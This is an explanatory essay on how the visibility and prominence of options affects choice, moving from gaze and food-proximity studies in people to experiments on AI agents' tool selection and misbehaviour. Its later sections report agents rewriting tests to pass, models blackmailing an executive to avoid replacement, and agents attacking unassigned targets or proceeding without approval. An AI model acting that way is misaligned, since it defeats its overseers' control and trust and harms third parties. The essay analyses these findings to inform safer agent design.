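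According to *On the Temporal Dynamics of Tool Use*, the researchers later thought the result fitted a readiness to grasp an object better than a readiness to use it. They did not claim that seeing a pan readies people to cook.

On average, people respond slightly faster when an object's handle matches the hand they respond with. *A meta-analysis of the object-based compatibility effect* (2019), by Azaad, Laham and Shields, combined 88 results from 2,359 participants and estimated the effect at 0.106 standard deviations, or about 10 milliseconds in a task where each answer takes roughly 600. If we treat 0.106 as the average difference within a person and assume a normal distribution, about 54 people in 100 would be faster when the handle matched the hand, and the other 46 would be slower.

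The effect may also have nothing to do with grasping. People respond faster to anything that appears on the same side as the key they have to press, even if its position is irrelevant to the task. Psychologists call this the Simon effect. A pan's handle sticks out to one side, so it might speed up a response on that side just as a dot would. When researchers showed people silhouettes of teapots whose spouts stuck out further than their handles, people responded faster on the side of the spout, even though teapots are picked up by the handle. But when researchers placed objects in front of or behind a clear screen, they found the handle effect only for objects in front, which participants could have reached. That result is hard to explain just by which side the handle is on.

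Warman, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Is there a lower visual field advantage for object affordances?*, tried to separate the two explanations in preregistered experiments. They centred each picture by its width, so that the handle stood out less to one side. In the first experiment, 68 participants took an average of 623 milliseconds to respond whether or not the handle matched the hand. In the second, 68 other people responded about 13 milliseconds faster with a match when the object appeared in the lower half of the field of view, where people handle most things, but no faster when it appeared in the upper half. Unlike in previous experiments, participants had to keep their eyes still, which may have made the objects harder to recognise. Scerrati, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Corrigendum*, list several earlier experiments, with objects such as door handles and beer mugs, in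 which the effect was absent or reversed.

Perhaps both explanations are partly right. The experiments give some support to Mitchell's view that seeing an object can prepare the body to act on it. But even if a readiness to grasp caused the whole effect, the experiments wouldn't show that this readiness changes what people choose to do, since no participant reached for a pan, and none pressed a key because a pan was there.

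### Looking and choosing

Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel asked participants to rate 70 snacks from −10 to 10, then choose between pairs of them while a camera tracked their eyes. *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* reports that people more often chose the snack they had looked at for longer, even when they had rated the two equally.

Krajbich and his colleagues explained this with the attentional drift diffusion model. It treats a decision as a running total, E, that starts at zero between two barriers, one for each option. The total moves from moment to moment, and the person chooses the left or right option when it reaches that option's barrier. The direction in which it tends to move depends on where she is looking. *Testing necessary regional frontal contributions to value assessment and fixation-based updating* sets out the equations, which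 are in essence:

- Looking left: E(t) = E(t − 1) + d(V_left − θV_right) + noise
- Looking right: E(t) = E(t − 1) − d(V_right − θV_left) + noise

V is the value of each option to her, and d sets how fast the total moves. θ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the option she isn't looking at counts. If θ is 1, both options count in full and where she looks makes no difference. Krajbich and his colleagues found that a θ of about 0.3 fitted their participants best.

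Suppose two snacks are worth 3 and 4 to someone, and θ is 0.3. While she looks at the worse snack, the total moves towards it at a rate of 3 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.8. While she looks at the better one, it moves the other way at 4 − 0.3 × 3 = 3.1. (We can ignore d, which multiplies both.) If she spends a share g of her time looking at the worse snack, the average movement towards it is:

1.8g − 3.1(1 − g) = 4.9g − 3.1

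This is positive when g is more than 3.1/4.9, or about 63 per cent. Above that point, the model predicts that she is more likely to choose the snack she thinks is worse, although noise means she could still choose either one on a given occasion.

The same calculation for other pairs shows when gaze can mislead:

| Value of worse option | Value of better option | Share of gaze needed to favour the worse option |
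|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 4 | 51% |
| 3 | 4 | 63% |
| 2 | 4 | 81% |
| 1 | 4 | Impossible |

In the last case, the total moves towards the better option even while she stares at the worse one, because 1 − 0.3 × 4 is less than zero. So attention has most influence when the options are close in value and the wrong choice loses least. That is reassuring about snacks but less so about choices with higher stakes, because the share of gaze needed depends only on the ratio of the values. Options worth 30 and 40 have the same 63 per cent threshold as options worth 3 and 4, but choosing the worse one loses ten points instead of one.

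The model also predicts that looking at something unpleasant should make people less likely to choose it. If both options are worth −3, looking at the left one gives −3 + 0.9 = −2.1, which pushes the total away from it. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* reports that experimenters have found this effect with aversive items. Attention therefore seems to magnify the value an option already has for the person, unlike the bonus for a red border on a menu, which would make even a nasty dish more popular.

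### Whether gaze causes the choice

People look longer at things they like, so preference might explain why they both look at an item for longer and choose it. In a 2008 study, Armel, Beaumel and Rangel avoided this problem by deciding how long each of two items stayed in view. When an item was in view for longer, participants were 6 to 11 per cent more likely to choose it if it was appealing, and 7 per cent less likely if it was unappealing.

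Attention can also affect judgements that have a right answer, which a choice between two snacks arguably does not. In *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017) asked people to judge what they saw, and found that drawing their attention to one side biased their judgements in the way the model predicts. In such a task, the extra weight that people gave to what they were looking at was an error.

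Salience can have a similar effect. In 2012, Milica Milosavljevic and her colleagues varied the brightness of snack pictures and had people choose between them very quickly. At the highest speeds, brightness affected choices more than the participants' preferences did. Its effect was stronger when they were also doing another mental task, and when they had no strong preference between the snacks. Salience probably also has more effect on shoppers who are tired or distracted.

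The link between looking and choosing also has a more favourable interpretation. People don't always know how much they will like something, and they find out partly by looking at it and thinking about it, so they have to decide which option to look at again. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* argues that people's eye movements resemble those of someone making good use of limited time. *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior* works out the best way to direct attention in Krajbich's task and simulates it. Like the human participants, the simulated chooser picked the better snack more reliably, and decided faster, when the two snacks differed more in value. The match was only approximate. As the difference in value grew, human decision times fell along a roughly straight line, while the simulated ones fell along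 a curve.

If these models are right, a person whose eyes keep returning to one option has some reason to take it seriously, because she is probably still learning about it or has found it promising. But this depends on her eyes going where she has most to learn. It doesn't apply when a shop spotlights the product with the highest profit margin, or when an experimenter decides how long each snack stays on the screen.

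### Food within reach

Snack experiments last a few seconds per choice. To see whether opportunity affects how much people eat, Hollands, Carter and colleagues (2019), in *Altering the availability or proximity of food, alcohol, and tobacco products*, reviewed 24 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of health research. Some studies changed how many options were on offer or what proportion of them were unhealthy. Others changed how far away the food was. The reviewers wanted studies of alcohol and tobacco too, but found none. Their combined results, in standard deviations, were:

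| Change | Outcome | People | Effect | 95% interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer options of a food | How much people selected | 154 | −1.13 | −1.90 to −0.37 | Low |
| Fewer options of a food | How much people ate | 150 | −0.55 | −1.27 to 0.18 | Low |
| Food further away | How much people selected | 41 | −0.65 | −1.29 to −0.01 | Very low |
| Food further away | How much people ate | 1,098 | −0.60 | −0.84 to −0.36 | Low |

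An effect of −0.60 means that about 73 per cent of people with the food close by ate more than the average person who had it further away. That would be a large effect from moving a bowl. But "low" certainty means that the true effect may be substantially different. The rating is justified because the reviewers had concerns about bias in 20 of the 24 studies, and most of the studies took place in laboratories. The effect of distance was also larger in the studies at high risk of bias, which suggests that −0.60 is an overestimate.

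Hollands and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the evidence justified changing food environments, while asking for longer studies in real settings. Better evidence on proximity has been slow to arrive. *Restrict in store HFSS positioning* (2024), a review by the British charity Nesta of evidence on where shops put food high in fat, salt and sugar, still relied on the 2019 figures. There has been more progress on availability. James Reynolds and colleagues published a trial in 2021 in which 19 workplace cafeterias replaced some higher-calorie options with lower-calorie ones. Customers bought about 5 per cent fewer calories from the affected types of food, and about 11 per cent fewer when the cafeterias also reduced portion sizes. These reductions are useful but much smaller than the laboratory results suggested.

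We can explain the availability results without assuming that people feel pulled towards the options they see. Suppose a canteen sells six kinds of crisps and two kinds of fruit, and a customer who likes all eight equally picks one at random. She takes crisps 75 per cent of the time. If the canteen switches to two kinds of crisps and six of fruit, she takes crisps 25 per cent of the time, although she likes each item as much as before. Another customer may buy an apple only because his favourite crisps have gone, and that may be a sensible choice from what is left.

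Distance is harder to interpret. Crossing the room for a chocolate takes a little effort, which is a weak reason to go without. A woman who eats from the bowl at her elbow but wouldn't get up for it may be judging correctly in both cases, if the chocolate is worth slightly less to her than the effort of the walk. But she also sees the nearer bowl all afternoon, and has to decide again each time. If she notices it 20 times and has a one in ten chance of giving in each time, she has an 88 per cent chance of eating at least one chocolate. She might eat one even after deciding against it 19 times. People who move the biscuit tin to a high shelf seem to understand this, and most of them would say they are protecting a decision they have already made.

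### When experts see the right option first

Some people have better reason to trust the first option they think of. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed commanders of fire crews about decisions they had made at fires. The researchers expected the commanders to have compared at least two plans, but they had usually considered only one. A commander would recognise the kind of fire, think of a plan that suited it and imagine carrying it out. If he foresaw a problem he adjusted the plan, and he looked for another only if he couldn't make the first one work. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making.

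The commanders may have forgotten plans they rejected, and an interview can't establish that the plan they used was the best one. Games allow a better test, because strong players or computers can grade the options. In 1995 Klein's group asked chess players to think aloud about unfamiliar positions, and found that the first move they considered was usually much better than a legal move chosen at random. In 2003 Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab froze video clips of handball matches and asked players what the person with the ball should do. The options that came to mind early tended to be better than those that came later, and players who went on listing options sometimes gave up a good first idea for a worse one.

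The first good option that comes to mind isn't always the best, even for an expert. In 2012 Jerad Moxley and colleagues used a chess program to grade the moves that tournament players thought of first and the moves they chose after several minutes. Both experts and weaker players improved on their first move by thinking. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet had already found a reason why experts may fail to improve on their first idea. They gave strong players a position with a familiar way to win in five moves and a less familiar way to win in three. The players saw the familiar solution and said they were looking for a quicker one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the familiar one. When the experimenters changed the position so that the familiar solution no longer worked, players of similar strength found the shorter one. The training that brings a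 good option to mind can therefore also keep a player's attention on that option when a better one is available.

Klein admired expert intuition and Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting its errors, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they largely agreed about when to trust it. The situation has to contain regular cues to what will happen or what will work, and the person needs long practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Chess meets both conditions, as does much of the work of nurses in neonatal intensive care, some of whom can tell that a baby has an infection before blood tests confirm it. Picking individual shares fails the first, because prices already reflect most of what an investor could notice, so years of practice don't help much.

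People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who was known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues with his fingers and didn't wash his hands between patients, so his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting people. He presumably grew more confident with every case, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is not a reliable sign that an intuition is correct.

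Their conditions apply to particular judgements, so the same person can be right to trust one feeling about an option and wrong to trust another. Someone who has bought lunch in the same canteen for ten years finds out within seconds whether a pudding tastes as good as it looks, so when one looks delicious to her, it probably is. She gets no such feedback on what a daily pudding does to her arteries, because any harm may take decades to show and could have many other causes. Her feeling that a pudding is the right thing to have is therefore almost no evidence about its effect on her health.

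## How AI agents respond to options they can see

People can be wrong about why they chose something, and an AI agent's explanations of its own choices may be no more reliable. Researchers therefore mostly change what the agent can see and record what it does.

Most AI agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it is given. The developer gives the model a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and required inputs. If the model writes a tool's name and inputs, other software runs the tool and returns the result. A tool is therefore visible to the model when its listing is in the text the model receives.

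Suppose a user asks an agent for the capital of Australia. The model can answer correctly by itself, but it calls a tool for looking up places. There are at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | Why the agent calls the tool | What should make it call the tool less |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | It treats the listing as an order to use the tool | Saying that the tool is optional |
| Expectation | It treats the listing as a sign that someone expects it to use the tool | Saying that every conversation includes the same list |
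| Goal | The tool helps it complete the task | Giving it an equally good way to complete the task |
| Prominence | The tool stands out from the rest of the text | Moving the tool or describing it more plainly |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. They describe how an agent's behaviour depends on its input, so they don't require it to have beliefs or wishes like a person's. In "expectation", the agent infers something from the menu, as Sen's guest did when his host offered him cocaine.

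The salience effect is the change in how often an agent chooses an option when only the option's prominence changes. What the agent can do, and what it has learned about the user's wishes, must stay the same:

Salience effect = P(chosen | more prominent) − P(chosen | less prominent)

If an agent calls a tool in 30 of 100 runs when the tool is listed first and in 20 of 100 when it is listed last, the salience effect is 10 percentage points. Adding a tool to a list that lacked it doesn't measure this effect, because the agent couldn't have called the tool before. Adding the words "the user likes this one" doesn't measure it either, because they give the agent information about the user's preference.

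### The order and description of tools

Changing the order of a list comes closest to changing prominence alone, because the available options and the user's request stay the same. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, a request and two tools, and required them to call exactly one. When the two listings were identical, the models picked the first tool about 86 per cent of the time, a lead of about 72 points over the second.

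Learned expectations about order could still explain part of this gap. People often put their best suggestion first, so a model that has learned from human lists may treat first place as a recommendation. Wang ran every trial in both orders, so first place carried no information about which tool was better, but the models weren't given that information.

It is also unclear what counts as prominent to a language model. In a smaller exploratory experiment, DeepSeek-V3 and several OpenAI models picked the first of two neutral listings 80 to 97 per cent of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it only 21 per cent of the time. Experimenters can measure the brightness of a snack picture before anyone chooses a snack, but if we call a position prominent only because a model favours it, its prominence doesn't explain why the model favours it.

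Order mattered less when the listings differed. GPT-5.4-nano's preference for the first tool fell from 72 points to 47 when the listings were equivalent but not identical, and to zero when one of the tools didn't cover the region or language that the task needed. *BiasBusters* (2025) similarly reports that, among tools that do the same job, models with little preference for any particular tool often strongly preferred a position in the list. Likewise, where people look influences their choice of snack most when they value the snacks about equally.

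Adding several phrases of praise, such as "world-class", to a tool's description also raised its share of the models' choices by about 43 points. But praise describes a tool's quality as well as drawing attention to it, so this isn't purely a salience effect. In Wang's exploratory experiments, labelling the more heavily promoted tool "Sponsored" reduced its share by 26 to 34 points in four of five models. The label did little to make the tool less conspicuous, so it seems more likely that the models had been treating the praise as evidence and gave it less weight once it was labelled as advertising.

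If AI agents treated praise in a tool's listing as evidence that the tool was suitable, they often gave it too much weight. In one task, an agent needed a tool that could handle a 300 MB file and had to choose between one with a 5 MB limit and one with a 2 GB limit. GPT-5.4-nano picked the 5 MB tool half the time when its listing included no praise and 80 per cent of the time when it did. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that editing a tool's description, without changing the tool, could increase its use by GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B as much as tenfold.

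The models in Wang's experiment had to call one of two tools, so the experiment shows only that the order of the tools affects *which* one a model calls. It does not show that a prominent tool makes a model act when it has no need to.

### Calling tools without needing them

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, define a model's rate of tool overuse as:

O = α × β

A model's overuse rate is the share of all questions on which it calls a tool even though it can answer correctly without one. A model that can answer 80 questions out of 100 without tools, but calls a tool on half of those 80, has an overuse rate of 40 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, had a rate of more than 50 per cent on school maths problems. Two agent systems also called tools for problems they could solve without them, even though Qian and colleagues had told them to use tools only when necessary.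 Given that instruction, it is unlikely that the agents were simply treating the list of tools as an order to use them.

An unnecessary tool call may still be sensible, because a model that gets a sum right without a calculator today might get it wrong tomorrow. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) accounts for this by running each task without the tool, with the tool required, and with the model free to decide. Comparing the first two runs shows whether the tool helps, and the third shows whether the model calls it when it helps. This design can test the goal explanation, but it can't separate the other three, because all of them could lead a model to call a tool that doesn't help.

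Training may reward models for overusing tools. According to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), models misjudge which questions they can answer without tools, and training that rewards only correct final answers encourages unnecessary calls. Suppose a model is right 95 per cent of the time by itself and 96 per cent when it searches. Training that rewards only correct answers favours searching every time. If training also deducts the equivalent of two percentage points of accuracy for each search, it favours answering directly. On this account, overuse serves the goal that training rewarded, though the user may have preferred a quick answer.

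Models sometimes favour calling a tool even when they can't see one. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, compared how probable a model found four ready-made responses to a question: an answer, a tool call, a request for more information and an admission that it couldn't help. When the model had no tools, the tool call was always wrong, yet eight publicly available models rated it most probable in 9 to 67 per cent of cases. Ross and colleagues suspect that the models' training included many examples of calling tools and few of declining to. Training a model of their own to prefer the right kind of response cut its rate from 19 per cent to 1.2 per cent. The same habit may explain some of the calls that models make when they can see a tool.

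AI agents also seem more likely to call a useless tool when the user's question supplies the tool's inputs. Suppose a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, and the only tool checks Nintendo Switch prices. The tool can't answer the question, but its inputs are a game title and a region, and the question contains both. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, tested five fairly small models on 5,050 cases like this. The models began to call the useless tool in 11 to 42 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with at most 0.16 per cent when the researchers paired questions and tools at random. When the tools had more inputs and the questions supplied them all, the rate rose to as much as 90 per cent.

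Liu and colleagues then replaced one of the spaces with something the question didn't supply, such as whether to include downloadable extras. This reduced calls by 58 per cent in one model and 83 per cent in another. The request was the same and the tool was useless in both versions, so the goal explanation works only if the models misclassified the tool as useful. They may have done so, because a tool whose spaces match the details in the request looks like the right one. But Liu and colleagues also found separate pathways inside the models, one for checking the tool's purpose and one for matching the details to the spaces, and the stronger pathway determined whether the model made the call. A match between question and tool therefore seems to encourage a call in its own right, much as a pan's handle may speed up the hand on the same side.

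A visible tool can also affect an agent that doesn't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models answered 98.2 per cent correctly without tools, but only 63.5 per cent when they had a tool on the same subject that couldn't answer the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4 per cent to 23.4 per cent, although it called the tool in only 7.8 per cent of trials. It could identify an anemometer without tools, but when it had a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly with the tool available.

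Expectation explains Flash-Lite's failures better than prominence does, because the model mostly left the tool alone. It behaved as if being given a tool meant it was expected to answer only the questions that tool was for. Paturi and colleagues favour a similar explanation, and they tested a short instruction saying that the tools were optional and didn't limit what the models could answer. With the instruction, Flash-Lite's score rose to 64.4 per cent, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 38 to 83.6 per cent. But the instruction also told the models to answer from their own knowledge, which might have helped whatever the cause of the failures was.

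Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, blame tool access for rule-breaking. They asked two models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, to make bank transfers above a $1,000 limit. With a transfer tool, Llama broke the limit or tried to in as many as 85 per cent of cases, depending on the framing of the request. Without the tool, it never gave advice that broke the rules. But a model without the tool can't make a transfer, so this compares advice with actions. The user had also asked for the transfer, so the models may have been following an instruction or trying to complete their task. On requests with no special framing, Llama broke the rule 63 per cent of the time and Mistral never did, although both had the same tool.

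### Giving models a way to stop

Researchers have also added options that let a model stop, rather than do more as in these experiments. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models a way to leave a conversation: a tool, a phrase they could write, or a question after each reply about whether to continue. When the models continued real users' conversations, they left 0.28 to 32 per cent of them, depending on the model and the method. Ensign and colleagues think the true range is more like 0.06 to 7 per cent, partly because the models were continuing conversations that other models had begun.

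Sometimes a model appeared to leave only because it had misunderstood the question. If a user had been asking for translations, for example, the model might treat the question about leaving as the next thing to translate. Such errors made up 22 per cent of the cases in which one model seemed to prefer to leave.

The option to leave was equally visible in every conversation, so visibility can't explain why a model left some conversations and stayed in others. The models tended to leave when users made harmful requests or were abusive, and sometimes when a user correctly pointed out a mistake. But how the option was presented did affect how often they left. When Ensign and colleagues asked models whether they wanted to leave or continue, they varied which answer was listed first, and some models strongly favoured whichever came first, or whichever came last, which is close to a pure salience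 effect. They also warn that mentioning the option in a model's standing instructions may lead it to expect that it is supposed to leave. A high rate of leaving is therefore weak evidence that a model prefers to leave.

Some coding agents cheated much less when they were given an option to stop. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions, and an agent could pass only by cheating, for example by rewriting the tests. On one set of 349 tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time. Zhong and colleagues then told the agents that if they found an error in the task, they should submit a particular message asking for human help, which would end the run. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9 per cent, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49 to 12 per cent. The change made much less difference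 to Claude Opus 4.1.

The original instructions had already told the agents to stop if they found a faulty test, so the fall in GPT-5's cheating doesn't show that it had cheated because it saw no alternative. The revised setup added a definite way of stopping, an instruction to use it, and a rule that agents got no further attempts once they had. The loss of further attempts probably explains little of the fall, because in a separate comparison, allowing repeated submissions raised the average rate of cheating only from 33 to 38 per cent. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the new instruction from that of the more prominent exit. Researchers could do this by giving every agent the same instruction and varying only where it appears.

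Instructions have a large effect. In a simpler set of tasks, Zhong and colleagues told the models to follow the specification, pass all the tests and leave the tests unmodified. Both GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85 per cent of the time. The rate stayed above 85 per cent without "pass all tests", so the models weren't cheating only because of that instruction. They may have treated passing as what the user expected, or as the goal that their training rewarded. When told to stop and explain any faulty test, GPT-5 cheated 1 per cent of the time and o3 33 per cent.

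### The dispute over agentic misalignment

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested what 16 models would do when harming someone seemed to be the way to protect themselves or their goals. In one scenario, a model managing a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. In passages reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic gives a version of the goal explanation, saying that such behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion.

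Critics object that the scenario makes it too obvious that the model could use the affair as leverage. Very few emails matter, one of them reveals the affair, and no legitimate action seems likely to prevent the model's replacement. A thriller reader would expect the affair to matter later. A model trained on many stories may continue this one in the expected way, even if it would behave differently with an ordinary inbox.

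Anthropic's researchers accepted much of this. They wrote that putting so many important facts close together might have made the harmful options unusually salient. They also mentioned a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model tends to use whatever information it has, named after the playwright's advice that a gun on stage should eventually go off. They acknowledged deliberately limiting the models' options, and said that real deployments usually offer better alternatives. These concessions involve two of the explanations, that a detail stands out and that it seems meant for use, and either can be true without the other.

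The researchers also had evidence that the presence of a harmful option wasn't enough to make models take it. In a related scenario, models could leak confidential documents to a competitor. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the company's plans and the model's goal, the models they tested didn't leak anything, even though they still could. So the motive made a difference. But this doesn't show that the models would have caused harm with the same motive and a less obvious opportunity. One could test that by placing the email about the affair among several hundred dull ones, while making sure the model still read it.

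The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being evaluated. This counts against the idea that it was only doing what it thought a test required. It could still have been continuing a story, since a model doing so might also say that the situation is real. The researchers also didn't assign runs to the two groups, so something else about a run could have affected both what Claude said and what it did.

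### Agents that exceeded their authorisation in 2026

When Anthropic published the study, it said it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. The clearest findings since then have also come from tests, but some of those tests affected outsiders. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found 19 cases of "unsanctioned action" by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol while evaluating their hacking skills. According to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*, the agents acted against real people and organisations, though the institute wasn't aware of any resulting real-world harm.

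The software developer Simon Willison found this "entirely unsurprising". He quotes the institute as saying that it deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off safeguards that the developers normally apply. Those conditions help explain how the agents could act as they did, but not why they went after targets that nobody had given them. IT Brief UK reports the institute's explanation that the agent persistently pursued the objective its operators had assigned, which supports the goal explanation.

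A newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, also behaved badly in independent tests. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, OpenAI's documentation describes evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain open-source software. These simulations are weak evidence of how often the model would attempt such attacks in ordinary use.

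They also don't show that Astra acted because it could see the targets. An agent has to be aware of a target to attack it, but it may leave alone many targets it is aware of. Astra may have been pursuing its objective persistently, as the institute said of the agent in its own evaluation, or it may have been responding to a prominent target. The attacks alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

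Socket adds that Astra sometimes asked for permission and then continued without a human's approval, which is more revealing. It is hard to believe that Astra was treating the option as an order in those runs, since nobody needs to ask permission to do what they have been told to do. It also didn't have permission, because a lack of reply is not approval.

Researchers could test whether visibility contributed by repeating the simulations with the same targets in reach and changing only how prominent they were. One version might name an out-of-scope target in the agent's briefing, and another might mention it halfway down a long file. If the agent attacked equally often in both versions, prominence would have made no difference. If it attacked in 30 per cent of runs with the briefing but only 10 per cent with the file, prominence could account for as much as 20 points. The researchers would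 also have to check that the agent had read the relevant part of the file, because it would not attack a target it never saw.

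## How an AI system can represent an option without treating it as a command

In OpenAI's simulations, Astra sometimes asked for permission and then continued without an answer. A designer could make this less likely by having the agent record separately whether it *can* do something and whether it *may*, and by blocking the action until somebody gives permission.

Suppose Maya runs an online shop and asks an AI agent to repair a checkout program that charges some customers twice. She gives it a test copy and plans to install the repaired version herself. While looking for the fault, the agent opens a settings file and finds a password for the shop's live system. It could log in and change the live program directly. Maya hasn't mentioned the password.

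### Five questions about an option

The agent could keep a record of each option, with separate answers to five questions:

| Question | Repairing the test copy | Using the password |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent do it? | Probably | Almost certainly |
| Does it serve the task? | Yes | Yes, but slightly less well |
| Is it authorised? | Yes, by Maya | No |
| Has anyone entitled to do so asked for it? | Yes, Maya has | No |
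| Why did it come to notice? | Maya described the fault | The password was in a file the agent opened |

Authorising an action and asking for it are easy to confuse. Maya has authorised the agent to run any test on the copy, but she hasn't asked for a particular one. She could also ask for something she has no right to authorise, such as reading a supplier's private emails. The record therefore has to show whether the person asking had the right to authorise the action.

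The record should also allow the answer "unknown". An agent limited to yes and no would have to treat Maya's silence as either consent or a ban on everything she forgot to mention. If the answer is yes, the entry should include the terms. An entry such as "Maya, test copy only, until Friday" makes it harder to assume that permission to edit the copy extends to the live system.

How an agent came to notice an option is not a reason to take it, but it can cast doubt on the agent's other answers about that option. If a note beside the password reads "AI agents should use this for urgent repairs", the agent needs to find out who wrote the note before it changes its entry on whether it is authorised to use the password. Language models are often more likely to choose a tool that comes first in a list, so a designer might have the agent estimate again how useful its options are with the list in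 a different order.

### Choosing, asking and refraining

With these records, the agent could decide what to do as follows:

1. List the options, including asking Maya a question and stopping work.
2. Remove the options that the agent can't carry out.
3. Remove those that nobody entitled has authorised. If somebody might authorise one of them, add the option of asking for permission.
4. If someone entitled has asked for one of the remaining options in particular, take it, unless it would cause serious harm or someone with more authority has ruled it out.
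5. Otherwise, choose the option that best serves the task after allowing for side effects, delay and the trouble of answering questions.
6. Check the record again after each step, because Maya may have withdrawn her permission or the situation may have changed.

The list of options includes stopping because an agent that could choose only among tools would have to use one. But stopping can cause harm, as when an agent stops halfway through installing an update and leaves a shop unable to take payments.

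*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a similar check called an adoption filter. The filter determines when a candidate goal becomes an intention, for example after a person has approved it. A separate monitor then tracks whether circumstances still support the intention. A language model may propose plans, but the software around it controls whether they are adopted, following explicit rules. This division makes sense because a model that overrates a shortcut may also be too quick to record it as authorised. If the shop's software rejects the password until Maya approves its use, the agent can't open the live system even if its own record wrongly shows her approval.

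### SayCan and the stored password

An early system for controlling robots, described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), combined the answers to the first two questions. It used a language model to help a robot carry out requests in a kitchen. The model had a lot of information about kitchens in general but none about the one the robot was in. If someone had spilled a drink, it might suggest a vacuum cleaner when there wasn't one.

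Their system, SayCan, gave the robot a fixed list of skills with short descriptions, such as "find a sponge". At each step it worked out two numbers for every skill. One was how probable the language model found the description as the next step in carrying out the request. The other was the robot's chance of completing the skill from its current position. SayCan then multiplied them:

Score = usefulness for the instruction × chance of success

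The robot carried out the skill with the highest score, the system added that skill to the plan, and the process started again. It ended when the language model's next step was "done".

The chance of success came from a value function, a learned estimate of future reward. In training, the robot received a reward of 1 for completing a skill and 0 for failing, so its expected reward equaled its probability of success. If a failed attempt makes no progress, the product is the chance that the skill will advance the request. Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 tasks and report that adding the estimates of success nearly doubled the robot's performance.

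SayCan scores each action by multiplying its usefulness for the request by its chance of success, so being able to do something is not in itself a reason to do it. Suppose someone asks for a sponge, and the robot is certain to succeed if it picks up an apple instead. Picking up the apple scores 0 × 1 = 0. If finding the sponge has a usefulness of 0.5 and a 0.4 chance of success, it scores 0.2 and is chosen. If SayCan added the two numbers, the apple would score higher, 1 to 0.9, because easy actions would get a bonus even when they were useless.

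Suppose Maya's agent used SayCan's rule. Using the password is more likely to succeed, because the live system contains real payments that make the fault easier to find. But that option is slightly less useful, because the fault would remain in Maya's test copy.

| Option | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product | Authorised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the test copy | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | Yes |
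| Using the password | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.665 | No |

SayCan's rule selects the password. The calculation is correct, since using the password is more likely to advance the repair, but the formula has no term for permission. If a filter first removes every unauthorised option, the agent repairs the test copy, even though the scores of the two options haven't changed.

One could instead multiply by a third number, the probability that the option is authorised. That rules the option out when the probability is zero. But if the agent thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Maya would count using the password as part of the job, the password scores 0.665 × 0.9 = 0.5985, which is still higher than the alternative's 0.56. The same happens whenever the probability is above about 84 per cent (0.56 ÷ 0.665). The agent would then risk breaking into Maya's live system for a slightly better chance of finishing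 the repair, when it could have asked her.

Whether to ask straight away depends on what else the agent can do. Suppose there is an even chance that Maya would agree to the use of the password, and that interrupting her costs the equivalent of 0.1. Asking first is worth 0.5 × 0.665 + 0.5 × 0.56 − 0.1, or about 0.51, which is less than 0.56. So the agent should try the test copy first. If that fails, asking is worth 0.5 × 0.665 − 0.1, or about 0.23, and stopping is worth nothing, so it should ask. (This assumes that the failure reveals nothing about whether the password would work.)

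Leaving out permission was reasonable in SayCan because the researchers had chosen the robot's skills themselves and could exclude anything they didn't want it to do. A software agent that can write and run its own commands isn't limited to a set of skills chosen in advance.

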